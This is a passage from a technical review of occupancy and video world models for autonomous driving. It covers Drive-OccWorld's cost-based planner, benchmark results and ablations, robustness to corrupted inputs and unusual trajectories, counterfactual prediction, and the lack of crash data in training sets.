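The planner starts with a set of candidate moves, each a displacement over the next half-second. A sampler spreads them over the ground around the car, guided by the command. The planner then adds up three costs for each candidate $\tau$:

$$f(\tau) = C_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + C_{\text{road}}(\tau) + C_{\text{volume}}(\tau)$$

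The agent-safety cost penalises moves into, or too close to, voxels that the forecast assigns to other road users. The road-safety cost penalises leaving the drivable area. The learned-volume cost comes from a map that a small network computes from the decoder's features, and it can reflect factors that the two hand-written rules omit. The planner picks the candidate trajectory with the lowest total cost.

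In the street with the van and the cyclist, the costs might look like this. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Agent safety | Road safety | Learned volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, 4.0 m | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Half a metre to the left, 3.9 m forward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |
| Slow down, 2.5 m forward | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Going straight on would bring the car too close to the van. Slowing down is safest by the two hand-written rules but has a high cost on the learned map, perhaps because human drivers seldom brake at this point. The planner therefore moves left. It would go straight on without the agent-safety cost and slow down without the learned cost.

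After the cost comparison, the program encodes the chosen move together with the command. Another network compares this encoding with the decoder's features and outputs a corrected move. Yang and colleagues call this step BEV refinement. They describe no second cost comparison after it, so the corrected move could have a higher cost than the original, although training discourages moves into occupied space.

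The corrected move becomes the action for the next forecast. In symbols, with $s$ for the forecast and $a$ for the action,

$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{W}(o_{\le 0},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{\le t}), \qquad a_{t+1} = \mathrm{refine}\big(\arg\min_{\tau} f(s_{t+1}, \tau)\big)$$

The planner thus scores all the candidates for a step against the same forecast, which depends on the moves already chosen and not on the candidate itself. If the cyclist would brake on seeing the car move left, the forecast can include that reaction only after the planner has chosen to move left.

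The planner also commits to one step at a time. Suppose that after moving left, the car is facing the cyclist, and its best next move has a cost of 0.9. If it had slowed down first, its next move would have had a cost of 0.3. The total cost is 1.6 for moving left and continuing, and 1.1 for slowing down and continuing, but the planner has already rejected the sequence with the lower total. The learned-volume cost could partly compensate by assigning a high cost to positions that tend to lead to trouble.

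Picking a minimum is a problem for training, because a tiny change in the costs usually leaves the choice unchanged and so gives the optimiser nothing to work with. Yang and colleagues therefore train the costs directly, using the human driver's move $\hat\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max_{\tau}\big[f(\hat\tau) - f(\tau)\big]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so the loss is zero when the human's move has the lowest cost. If the human in the example slowed down, the loss would be 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and training would adjust the costs to favour slowing down. Two other terms penalise the final move for its distance from the human's move and for entering occupied voxels.

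### Forecasting results

Drive-OccWorld scored an mIoU of 36.3 on Cam4DOcc's inflated labels over the next two seconds, against 26.8 for the forecaster released with the benchmark. On fine-grained labels, it scored 12.0 against 9.7. Yang and colleagues also tested it on Lyft-Level5, another driving dataset, where it scored 39.7 against 33.6 over 0.8 seconds.

These figures come from an extended version of the paper, dated January 2025. The version published in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, reports a much smaller lead.

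| nuScenes test | Cam4DOcc's forecaster | Drive-OccWorld, conference version | Drive-OccWorld, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated labels, present moment | 31.3 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| Inflated labels, next two seconds | 26.8 | 28.8 | 36.3 |
| Fine-grained labels, movable objects | 9.2 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Fine-grained labels, static objects | 17.8 | 17.9 | 21.2 |

(The fine-grained rows are for models that predict movable and static objects together, which is why the first of them differs from the 12.0 and 9.7 above.)

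The reason for the jump between versions is unclear. In the conference version, Drive-OccWorld is worse than the older forecaster at locating present objects but better at predicting the future, which suggests that it is specifically good at forecasting. In the extended version, it already leads by 8.5 points at locating present objects, so most of its 9.5-point lead over the next two seconds could come from locating them more accurately to begin with.

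Much of the error in both versions also comes from perception. The extended model's mIoU is only 39.8 for the present and falls just 3.5 points, to 36.3, for the future, so a better camera encoder might improve the forecast more than a better model of motion. The decline is small partly because the data include many parked and slow vehicles, which the benchmark keeps in the same place in the grid.

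The two versions also report different VPQ scores. Drive-OccWorld leads by 23.3 to 21.4 in the conference version and by 25.1 to 18.6 in the extended one. A predicted object counts as a match if its overlap with the real one is above 0.2, so it can be well out of place and still count as correctly followed. Yang and colleagues raised their own score from 23.3 to 33.2 without improving the forecast itself. The original procedure had often found several centres for one object, so they merged predicted centres that lay close together.

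### What each part contributes to the forecast

For their ablations, Yang and colleagues used a smaller set-up that took two sets of images as input and forecast one second ahead. They first tested the rescaling without supplying any action. The VPQ column gives scores calculated with the merged centres.

| Rescaling by | Future mIoU | VPQ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Semantics | 26.6 | 33.2 |
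| Ego motion | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Motion of others | 27.1 | 34.4 |
| All three | 28.3 | 34.5 |

Ego motion helps most, and adding the motion of other objects and the semantic step doesn't raise mIoU further. Ego motion alone makes the model slightly worse at following individual objects, but adding the other objects' motion corrects this. For the van and the cyclist, ego motion helps the model place both in the grid, and their motion helps it track which voxels belong to the cyclist. The semantic step, which was meant to remove the streaks, adds only 0.2 points.

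The ego-motion matrix extends to a future moment, so it contains information about where the car is going. Part of the 1.9-point gain may come from this information rather than from better use of the past.

The gains from action conditioning are smaller. Giving the decoder the true displacement raises future mIoU from 26.4 to 27.6, and the true velocity raises it to 27.5. A steering angle or a command adds only 0.4 points, probably because neither indicates how far the car will travel. Using all four together does no better than using displacement alone. The choice of training losses for occupancy matters about as much, with a 1.1-point difference between the simplest loss and the full combination.

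These tests show that the forecast improves when the model is given the car's actual movement. They can't check forecasts for other movements, because only the recorded future is available for comparison. In one published example, a higher speed brings the ego vehicle dangerously close to pedestrians, which is the right kind of response, but a few pictures can't show how reliable it is. Bae and Kim class Drive-OccWorld as an action-conditioned occupancy model and argue that most such models learn the effect of the car's movement only implicitly, from recorded combinations of scene and path.

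### Planning on recorded drives

Yang and colleagues tested the planner open-loop on nuScenes. The main measure, L2 error, is the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's. The collision rate is the percentage of planned positions that overlap with another road user in the recording.

Papers report L2 error either at exactly one, two and three seconds or as an average up to each of these times. The averages are lower because the early part of a path is easier to predict. The same Drive-OccWorld plans have a mean L2 error of 0.85 metres under the first protocol and 0.47 metres under the second, so only results from the same protocol are comparable.

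UniAD, the main baseline, is a 2023 end-to-end system that tracks objects, predicts their motion and plans in a single network. BEV-Planner is a simple planner without a world model. Both planners in the last two rows also receive ego status, meaning measurements of the car's current motion.

| Protocol | Planner | L2, 1 s | L2, 2 s | L2, 3 s | Mean L2 | Mean collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
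| At each moment | UniAD | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.31% |
| At each moment | Drive-OccWorld | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.29% |
| Average up to each moment | UniAD | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.12% |
| Average up to each moment | Drive-OccWorld | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.11% |
| Average, with ego status | BEV-Planner | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.34% |
| Average, with ego status | Drive-OccWorld | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.29% |

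(Collision rates in the last two rows are higher because a plan that has hit something also counts as a collision at all later moments.)

Drive-OccWorld's paths are closer to the human driver's than UniAD's are, with a mean error 17% lower under the first protocol. Drive-OccWorld needs only occupancy labels, whereas UniAD also needs labelled maps, boxes, motion and tracks. Their collision rates are nearly equal: identical at one and two seconds, and 0.64% for Drive-OccWorld against 0.71% for UniAD at three. If the planning test used the same 5,119 sequences as the forecasting test, that is a difference of three or four plans.

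The comparison with BEV-Planner is a better test of whether forecasting helps, because BEV-Planner makes no forecast and its average error is still within three centimetres of Drive-OccWorld's. BEV-Planner is slightly more accurate at one second, while Drive-OccWorld is more accurate by eight centimetres at three seconds. This would be expected if the forecast helped, since the car's current motion is nearly enough to plan the first second. But the systems also differ in other ways, and eight centimetres is a small gain for so much extra computation.

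Some of the remaining error builds up from step to step. When Yang and colleagues supplied the human driver's actual path as the action instead of the planner's own choices, the mean L2 error fell from 0.85 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.16%. They present this as an upper bound, which no planner can reach by better forecasting alone because the supplied path already contains much of the answer.

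The planning results are identical in both versions of the paper, although the forecasting scores differ by more than seven points. The planning figures most likely come from the earlier model, so it is unknown whether the better forecasts led to better plans.

### What each part contributes to the plan

The ablation of the planner covers the first 1.5 seconds.

| Removed | Mean L2 error | Mean collision rate |
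|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 m | 0.09% |
| Agent-safety cost | 0.32 m | 0.16% |
| Road-safety cost | 0.29 m | 0.11% |
| Learned-volume cost | 0.28 m | 0.14% |
| Refinement | 0.37 m | 0.20% |

Each part of the design reduces collisions. Among the costs, agent safety matters most. The learned-volume cost reduces collisions without changing the mean L2 error, so a plan can become safer without moving closer to the human driver's path. However, all the collision rates are so low that each difference amounts to only a few plans.

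Refinement matters more than any single cost, and without it the collision rate more than doubles. A developer can look up which voxel gave a candidate trajectory a high cost, but can't inspect the network that produces the final trajectory in the same way. If the car hit the van, the developer could use the costs to explain why the planner had initially chosen to move left, but not why the refinement had changed that move.

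Yang and colleagues did not test Drive-OccWorld in closed-loop driving or on a set of rare scenarios. The project page shows the system steering around stopped vehicles and slowing down for pedestrians in ordinary city traffic. Average results on nuScenes can't show what it would do if a car cut in two metres ahead. Results from *WorldOcc* (2026), which introduces an occupancy simulator for closed-loop tests, suggest that the lack of such tests is a serious gap. Across nine planner variants, closed-loop scores had almost no correlation with open-loop error (0.14) or open-loop collision rate (0.12).

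### Does the planner need the occupancy forecast?

A year later, Mei and Yang, who also led the work on Drive-OccWorld, and their colleagues introduced IR-WM in *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models* (2025). Drive-OccWorld builds each future grid from blank queries. Because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, IR-WM instead keeps the previous grid of features and adds only the predicted change. It then rescales the result by predicted semantics and ego motion, much as Drive-OccWorld rescales its memory.

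This improved the forecasts slightly on inflated labels, from 36.3 to 37.2, and more on fine-grained ones, from 12.0 to 14.5. Mei and colleagues also reconsidered how the action enters the decoder. In the Drive-OccWorld experiments, cross-attention did better on most measures than adding the action to each cell. In IR-WM, addition was marginally better (13.9 against 13.8) and needed fewer parameters, so this choice seems to matter little.

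The more important experiment compared three ways of linking the forecast to the planner.

| What the planner uses | Mean L2 error | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted features, and predicted occupancy to select candidates | 0.52 m | 764 ms |
| Predicted features only | 0.53 m | 706 ms |
| Present features only | 0.87 m | 558 ms |

The first row is Drive-OccWorld's approach. Mei and colleagues concluded that selecting candidate trajectories by predicted occupancy is largely unnecessary, because it reduces the error by only a centimetre and takes longer. But the predicted features are very useful, because the error rises by 34 centimetres without them. On this account, the decoder still has to forecast, but the planner can use its internal features without first turning them into labelled voxels.

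This comparison gives no collision rates, which weakens the evidence against occupancy-based selection. The selection step is mainly meant to avoid collisions, and L2 error measures that poorly. In the Drive-OccWorld ablation, removing the agent-safety cost added only four centimetres to the L2 error but nearly doubled the collision rate.

IR-WM's results leave open whether selecting candidate trajectories by occupancy reduces collisions. IR-WM plans without that step, and its mean collision rate is 0.17%, against 0.29% for Drive-OccWorld. But all of the improvement comes at three seconds, where the rate falls from 0.64% to 0.16%. IR-WM's rate is slightly higher at two seconds (0.20% against 0.17%) and higher at one second (0.14% against 0.05%), when there is the least time to correct the plan. These tests were also open-loop.

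*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses occupancy to choose a trajectory, but it scores 12 complete three-second candidates instead of planning half a second at a time. Ten of the candidates come from patterns in recorded driving, and two are slower alternatives. The planner first chooses the best candidate for the current scene. It then compares the forecast with a copy of that scene and considers a different trajectory only if the forecast shows additional risk.

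In the narrow street, the forecast leaves the parked van in the same place, so it adds no further risk from the van. The cyclist's approach adds risk, and the planner may switch to a slower candidate. The correction can only raise a candidate's risk. This is cautious, but it means the planner can't take advantage of a forecast that a car ahead will pull away and free up space. RiskWorld also uses one forecast for all its candidates, so it can't represent how the cyclist would react to the ego vehicle's actions.

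RiskWorld has the lowest collision rate at three seconds among the systems in its comparison and runs at 11.5 frames per second. But it uses more information than Drive-OccWorld, namely a map and the labelled positions and motion of other road users. Its evaluation is also open-loop. *OccWAM* (2026), which generates future occupancy and the ego vehicle's motion together, reports state-of-the-art closed-loop driving results on Bench2Drive, a simulator-based benchmark.

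## When forecasts fail with faulty inputs and unfamiliar actions

Driving forecasts are usually scored on clean inputs, recorded manoeuvres and drives that nearly all ended safely. The scores therefore don't show how well a forecast works when there is mud on a lens, when the planner considers a swerve that no driver made in the training data, or when a crash is about to happen. They also don't show whether engineers studying an incident can use the forecasts to work out what would have happened in that particular episode if the car had braked sooner.

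### Faulty input

Zheng, Hu and colleagues built the OccStress benchmark to measure how input errors affect occupancy forecasts. It has 21 families of corruption: eight for camera images (such as snow, darkness and dead cameras), eight for lidar scans and five for the occupancy grids themselves. Its 10,827 test moments come from nuScenes, Waymo's public dataset and the CARLA simulator. The researchers tested five forecasters on the usual task of predicting the next three seconds from the current and earlier grids.

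Errors enter in one of two ways. In the upstream track, a program damages the camera images or lidar scans, a separate network estimates occupancy from them, and the forecaster uses that estimate. This is close to what would happen in a car. In the manual track, the program edits the true grids, for example by deleting patches of filled voxels or swapping labels. This shows how the forecaster itself responds to a known error.

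The table gives the upstream results on nuScenes, as the usual average mIoU.

| Forecaster | True occupancy | Cameras, clean | Cameras, corrupted | Cameras and lidar, clean | Cameras and lidar, lidar corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccWorld | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| DOME | 26.8 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 14.4 |
| COME | 34.5 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| I²-World | 39.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
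| GenieDrive | 42.6 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 |

GenieDrive loses 24.8 points when it forecasts from clean camera images instead of true occupancy, and only two more when the images are corrupted. Camera input also shrinks the differences between forecasters. GenieDrive leads OccWorld by 25 points with true occupancy but by less than eight with cameras, so a car that relies on cameras would lose much of the progress made on the standard benchmark.

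The two-point loss from corruption is an average that includes mild corruptions and tests in which only older frames were corrupted. Some losses were much larger. When heavy fog affected the current lidar scan, I²-World's score fell from 21.4 to 6.5.

The choice of occupancy estimator can affect forecasts more than the weather does. ALOcc, a camera-based estimator, scores higher on clean images than STCOcc, the estimator used for the camera results in the table (44.0 against 41.7). Yet switching from STCOcc's estimates to ALOcc's roughly halves the forecast scores, from 17.3 to 9.3 for I²-World and from 17.8 to 8.9 for GenieDrive. The reason isn't clear.

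The gap between scores with true occupancy and scores with estimated occupancy widened on another dataset. On Waymo's data, GenieDrive scored 40.0 with true occupancy but 6.5 with occupancy estimated from clean camera images. The forecasters had been trained only on nuScenes, although the estimator had been trained on Waymo's recordings.

### A bad current frame

Ideally, a forecaster would use earlier frames to correct a bad one. Suppose spray from a lorry briefly hides a cyclist. The cyclist is missing from the current grid but clearly visible in those from the past two seconds, so a person would assume that the cyclist is still there.

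To test this, Zheng and colleagues corrupted one input grid at a time. An error in the current grid lowered mIoU by 17% to 23%, depending on the forecaster. The same error in the oldest grid that all five models use, from 1.5 seconds earlier, lowered it by about 1% or less. In the manual track, deleting large patches from only the current grid lowered I²-World's score from 39.8 to 22.6. Deleting patches from all the earlier grids instead lowered it to 38.5.

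The forecasters thus recover quickly once the view clears, but they make little use of the past while the view is blocked. Their training may explain this. In clean data the newest grid is always accurate, so training does little to teach a model to check it against older ones. Zheng and colleagues tried to change this by training I²-World further on a mixture of clean and corrupted clips, but its scores on corrupted input got slightly worse. The run lasted only 1,200 steps, so a longer one might still work.

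A less expected weakness appeared when whole scenes, including the future grids, were mirrored left to right to imitate driving on the other side of the road. I²-World's score hardly changed, but GenieDrive's fell from 42.6 to 22.7 and COME's from 34.5 to 19.1. Unfamiliarity with left-hand traffic probably doesn't fully explain these drops, since nuScenes includes Singapore, where people drive on the left.

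A missing object is the most dangerous of these errors for a planner. If the cyclist disappears from the current grid, the forecast will probably omit the cyclist for the next three seconds too, and a planner that penalises moves into occupied voxels won't penalise pulling out. Phantom objects make the car brake unnecessarily. They made up 18.5% of the wrong voxels in STCOcc's estimates, but the manual track has no corruption that imitates them.

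The manual corruptions are also harsher than typical errors. When Zheng and colleagues copied the estimators' real mistakes into otherwise perfect grids, the effect on I²-World was 17% to 51% as large as that of the matching manual corruption. Even so, the objects that STCOcc missed in the current frame lowered the forecast score by 8.8 points.

### Actions the recordings don't contain

Even with perfect input, a forecast is of little use for choosing between manoeuvres unless it changes correctly with the manoeuvre. Bae and Kim explain that this is hard to learn from recorded data because each scene comes with only one trajectory, the one the driver took.

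When a road bends to the left, almost every recorded driver steers left, and the scene swings to the right in the car's view. A network can learn to predict this swing from the shape of the road without using the steering input. Its forecasts will score well, because drivers in the test recordings also follow the bend. But if a planner uses the network to forecast the result of going straight on to avoid a fallen cyclist, the network may still predict the swing to the right.

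Bae and Kim's benchmark separates the scene from the trajectory. They took 150 nuScenes validation scenes and gave each one nine new trajectories by changing the car's speed, the curvature of its path or both. To measure how unusual a trajectory is, they describe it with 18 numbers (two coordinates and a heading at each of six future moments), put these on a common scale and calculate the average distance to the 30 most similar trajectories in the training data:

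$$s(a) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} \lVert \tilde a - \tilde a_j \rVert$$

A trajectory is ordinary if it scores at or below the 90th percentile of the training trajectories, tail if it scores between the 95th and 99th, and out of distribution if it scores above the 99th. Each group has 450 trajectories. In the out-of-distribution group, the heading differs from that of the recorded path from step to step, and these differences typically add up to 86 degrees over three seconds.

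Nobody recorded what the car would have seen on these paths, so Bae and Kim calculate it. Suppose a stopped lorry is 35 metres ahead, and the recorded car covers 15 metres in the next two seconds. The recorded grid then shows the lorry 20 metres away. For a new trajectory that covers 25 metres, the program shifts the grid by 10 metres, so the correct forecast puts the lorry 10 metres away. A model still influenced by the recorded pattern might put it at 15 metres, and the planner would then overestimate the room left to brake.

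The scores below are mIoU averaged over all six half-second steps, with true past occupancy as input. The last row is the frozen-world baseline, which needs no training.

| Forecaster | Ordinary | Tail | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| COME | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| I²-World | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Last frame, moved along the given path | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

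I²-World beats ReCast on recorded trajectories, but ReCast is better in all three groups here. Its lead grows from 3 points on ordinary trajectories to 8 on out-of-distribution ones. The lead also grows with time, from less than one point after half a second to almost 13 after three seconds on out-of-distribution trajectories. Nearly all of ReCast's advantage comes from its geometric alignment of future grids with past ones, which added 21 points to its out-of-distribution score.

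The frozen-world baseline, which shifts the occupancy grid and assumes that nothing moves, beats every learned model on out-of-distribution trajectories. The test favours it somewhat, since the correct answers are also shifted grids. The baseline scores zero in space the car hasn't yet seen, where ReCast scores 6.9. But ReCast's forecasts of cars, pedestrians and other movable objects were slightly worse than the baseline's (27.8 against 29.3). During a violent swerve, a planner might do better to use plain geometry for everything already in view and a learned model only for the rest.

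All of the learned models respond to the action. When Bae and Kim gave each model a different trajectory from the same group but kept the correct answer the same, every model's accuracy fell. However, I²-World and COME often move the scene by the wrong amount.

The results are less alarming for real driving for two reasons. First, some of the strangest trajectories may be impossible for a car. In a later check, 183 of the 450 out-of-distribution trajectories failed the stricter test of speed and acceleration. Among those that passed both this test and a check on the shifted grids, ReCast still led I²-World by seven points. Second, perception errors shrink the gap between the models. From camera images, the two were about equal on ordinary and tail trajectories, and ReCast led by only 2.8 points on out-of-distribution ones (14.1 against 11.2).

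Tests of video models have a similar gap. ACT-Bench compares the car's path in a generated video with the commanded path, an idea *VehDyn* credits it with introducing. On a comparable measure, *BirdDreams* reports an average position error on nuScenes 36% lower than that of a version of OmniDreams, another driving model. But the commanded paths in that test all came from the recordings, so it doesn't show how well either model follows unusual ones. One remedy is to collect unusual paths in a simulator. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* uses drives from the CARLA simulator for both training and testing.

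### Why a planner seeks out the errors

A planner doesn't meet these errors at random. It compares many candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, which is the true cost plus an error:

$$\hat C(\tau) = C(\tau) + e(\tau)$$

Suppose braking has a true penalty of 0.8, and the model predicts this almost correctly because its training data includes a lot of braking. Ten unusual swerves each have a true penalty of 1.0, but the model's errors on them range from −0.5 to +0.5. The model will probably rate at least one swerve below 0.8, and the planner will choose it. The more unfamiliar actions the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that the model wrongly rates as safe.

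*SAFER* (2026) gives a formal account of this bias. A planner that searches beyond the world model's data may find better actions than the recorded ones, but the model's errors there also distort its choice. Correcting those errors would require data from failures, which developers can't collect on public roads.

### What would have happened in this episode

Suppose that in a recording, a car approaches a parked van, with nobody else in view for the first 1.5 seconds. Then a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and the car passes just in front of them. An engineer wants to know what would have happened if the car had slowed down at 1.5 seconds.

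The usual method is to give a world model the first part of the recording and the slower trajectory, and let it generate the rest. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this predicts what usually happens rather than what would have happened in this episode. The first part of the recording contains no sign of the pedestrian, so the model will most likely generate an empty road. That is a reasonable prediction for a car slowing down near a parked van, but it is wrong here because somebody was standing behind the van.

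The argument rests on a recipe for counterfactuals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: use everything in the recording, including the later part, to infer the state of the world. Here, a pedestrian was behind the van and about to cross.
2. Action: replace what the car did with what it might have done.
3. Prediction: work out what follows from that state and that action.

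World models normally skip the first step. In symbols, let $w$ be a possible state of the world, $h$ the first part of the recording, $r$ the rest of it, $b$ the alternative action and $v$ the resulting video. The usual method samples from

$$p_{\text{usual}}(v) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid h)\; p(v \mid w, b)$$

whereas the counterfactual is

$$p_{\text{counterfactual}}(v) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid h, r)\; p(v \mid w, b)$$

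The two formulas differ only in the information about $w$ available to the model. If a pedestrian emerges from behind one parked van in a thousand, the first formula gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.001, while the second gives nearly 1 because the recording shows the pedestrian. A better video generator wouldn't close this gap, since even a perfect one would leave the pedestrian out of 999 videos in a thousand.

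Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers of Vista and Drive-WM describe their models as capable of counterfactual prediction, and that Waymo makes a related claim. To test Vista and another model, DrivingWorld, they needed to know what would really have happened, which no recording of a real road can show. They used CARLA, where the same scene can run several times. In each of 186 cases, they ran it three times:

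- The car follows its original path and an event occurs, such as a vehicle emerging from a side street.
- The car speeds up, slows down or stops, and the same event occurs. This is the correct answer, $P$.
- The car makes the same change, but the event never happens. This is the reference for a missed event, $U$.

The runs share 1.5 seconds of history, followed by one second to predict. An image network measures how similar a generated video $v$ is to $P$ and to $U$, and a formula turns the difference $\Delta$ between the two similarities into a "recovered fraction":

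$$\mathrm{Rec}(v) = \frac{\Delta(v) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}$$

A video identical to the correct answer scores 1, and one identical to the version without the event scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the video resembles both equally.

| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista, with later frames | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld, with later frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
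| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the usual method, the videos were closer overall to the world in which nothing happened. The failure was worst for vehicles coming from side streets, where the event first appears in the later part of the recording.

### Moving the evidence

The "later frames" columns show a remedy that needs no training. A depth network estimates how far away each pixel is in the later part of the recording. The program then turns the pixels into coloured 3D points and calculates where they would appear from the car's position on the alternative path. In the example, the pedestrian's pixels move to where a camera further back would have seen them. The world model fills in areas where there is no evidence, and a final step pastes the reliable pixels back over its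 output.

Most of the improvement comes from moving the pixels. This step alone, with the usual method's output filling the gaps, gave 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. Using the world model to fill the gaps and then doing the final pasting made the images look better but hardly changed whether the event appeared in them. The experiment therefore supports the diagnosis that information was missing, but it doesn't show that a world model can infer a scene's hidden state by itself.

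The recovered fraction can also be high when the inserted pixels come from the wrong case. When Zhang and colleagues used pixels from a different case with a similar event, Vista still scored 0.62, close to its 0.66 with pixels from the right case in the same test. A second measure, which compares the images region by region, separated the two, giving a distance of 0.56 for the wrong case and 0.23 for the right one.

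Both models were also trained on real footage, so CARLA's simulated images may have lowered their scores. The pedestrian behind the van is only an illustration, because the researchers collected just ten pedestrian cases, too few to report separately.

The method's main limitation is that other road users in the simulator follow a fixed script whatever the car does. This is reasonable over one second, about the time drivers need to notice something and respond, but not over five. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may stop to see what it does, or may speed up, but the simulated pedestrian will take the same steps as in the recording. The method in its present form isn't enough for questions of legal liability, where the answer may depend on what the other person would have done.

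A planner on the road can't use this remedy, because the later frames don't exist yet. It has to rely on the usual kind of prediction, and one generated video will almost never show a one-in-a-thousand pedestrian. The planner would need about 3,000 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing that pedestrian at least once. The counterfactual error causes harm later, when developers use replays to judge or retrain the planner. If the pedestrian is missing from the replay, speeding up past the van looks safe, and training on such replays would teach the planner to speed up.

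### Crashes missing from the data

The last kind of failure occurs even when everything relevant is in view. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, starts from the fact that driving datasets contain very few collisions. The dangerous situations they do contain nearly always end well, because the driver braked in time or somebody swerved. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases in which everyone escaped. This survivorship bias makes the model too optimistic about how dangerous situations end.

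One test used 100 dashcam videos in which the car with the camera crashes. Each world model was given a single image from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. People then judged whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Model trained with crashes |
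|---|---|---|---|
| Crash follows 0.5 s later (100 clips): collision shown | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| No crash, same dashcam source (50 clips): collision shown | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Even half a second before impact, when little is still uncertain, the two baselines generated videos without the crash in about nine cases out of ten. Most often, the ego vehicle slowed down, stopped or otherwise left the path it had been told to follow, so the baselines also failed to follow the given action. In many other videos, the gap stopped closing because the other vehicle kept pace or the scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each baseline. In the other videos without a crash, another road user changed course or vanished. In one example, a van crosses the car's path and hits it in the real recording but fades away in Vista's version.

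The third model, which the researchers call a neutral world model, starts from Stable Video Diffusion, the same public model that DriveDreamer-2 uses. They trained it on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 dashcam clips, 6,194 of which show crashes. A normal diffusion objective weights every part of the picture equally, so the sky and the road surface dominate. The researchers changed the objective to give extra weight to the areas inside the boxes around other road users, which are small but show whether there is a collision.

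The gap between 86% and 8% is far too large to be explained by the model associating dashcam footage with crashes, since the collision-free clips came from the same source. On nuScenes clips, no model showed a collision more than 1% of the time.

The crashes in the training data may not explain the whole lead over Vista and GEM. The neutral model was trained on thousands of other clips from the same dashcam collection, so its training covered these cameras and the rough paths that software estimated from the videos. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on the same kind of footage without the crashes.

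### What optimism does to a choice

A planner that relies on an optimistic model can't distinguish a dangerous trajectory from a cautious one, because the model predicts that both will end well. The Wisconsin researchers tested this by pulling a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the road in front of a van. For each of 60 moments from six trials, the world model generated one video in which the van kept going and one in which it braked. A program scored both videos for safety, progress and comfort and chose the better one. The researchers counted the choice as correct if it matched the safety driver's decision.

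Before the dummy began to cross, the program chose correctly every time with Vista's videos and 90% of the time with the neutral model's. Once the dummy was crossing, the program always chose to brake with the neutral model's videos, but did so only 30% of the time with Vista's. In one case, the neutral model's videos scored 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. Vista's scored 0.75 and 0.59, so the program would have driven on towards the dummy. In Vista's video, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van was supposed to be moving.

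In all three of its mistakes, the neutral model braked early, just before the dummy started moving. The van approached at only about 2 to 4 metres per second, and ten frames from the same trial are not independent tests, so the percentages are rough.

A larger test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving policies did well and the other failed. The program had to choose between their trajectories. Its average driving score was 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral model's. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959, and always choosing the same policy would have scored between 0.45 and 0.6, so using Vista's videos was only a little better than always choosing the same policy.

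Training on crashes could also make a planner too cautious. Counting repeated clips, crashes made up 41% of the neutral model's training data, far more than their share of real driving. The 8% false-alarm rate comes from four clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Even at 1%, a planner that requested one forecast per second would receive 36 false crash forecasts in an hour of uneventful driving. It would need confirmation from a second forecast or another sensor before braking hard.

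The neutral model is currently too slow to consult in time, because it needs about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video. Its input is also limited to the front camera's view, so a car coming from the side can hit the van without ever appearing in the input.

Developers can collect failures from simulation as well as from accident videos. *SAFER* lets partly trained driving agents make mistakes in simulation and continues each run until the consequences are clear, while an expert labels every state with the right action and its value. Developers can generate as many failures as they need this way, including ones caused by unusual actions that a planner might try.

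## Whether world models improve planning

A world model can improve a planner without ever running in the car. Developers use one in four main ways:

- To score candidates. While the car is driving, the model predicts what would follow from each of several trajectories, and the planner picks the one with the best predicted outcome.
- As a training objective. During training, the policy has to predict the next scene as well as a trajectory. Developers remove the prediction part before the policy drives.
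- As a pretrained backbone. Developers take a network that has learned to generate driving video and train it further to output trajectories.
- As a practice environment. The policy drives in a generated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it by rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones.

Only the first use needs a forecast while the car is driving, so a video model that takes many seconds to generate a clip can still be useful for the other three.

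### Why open-loop scores are weak evidence

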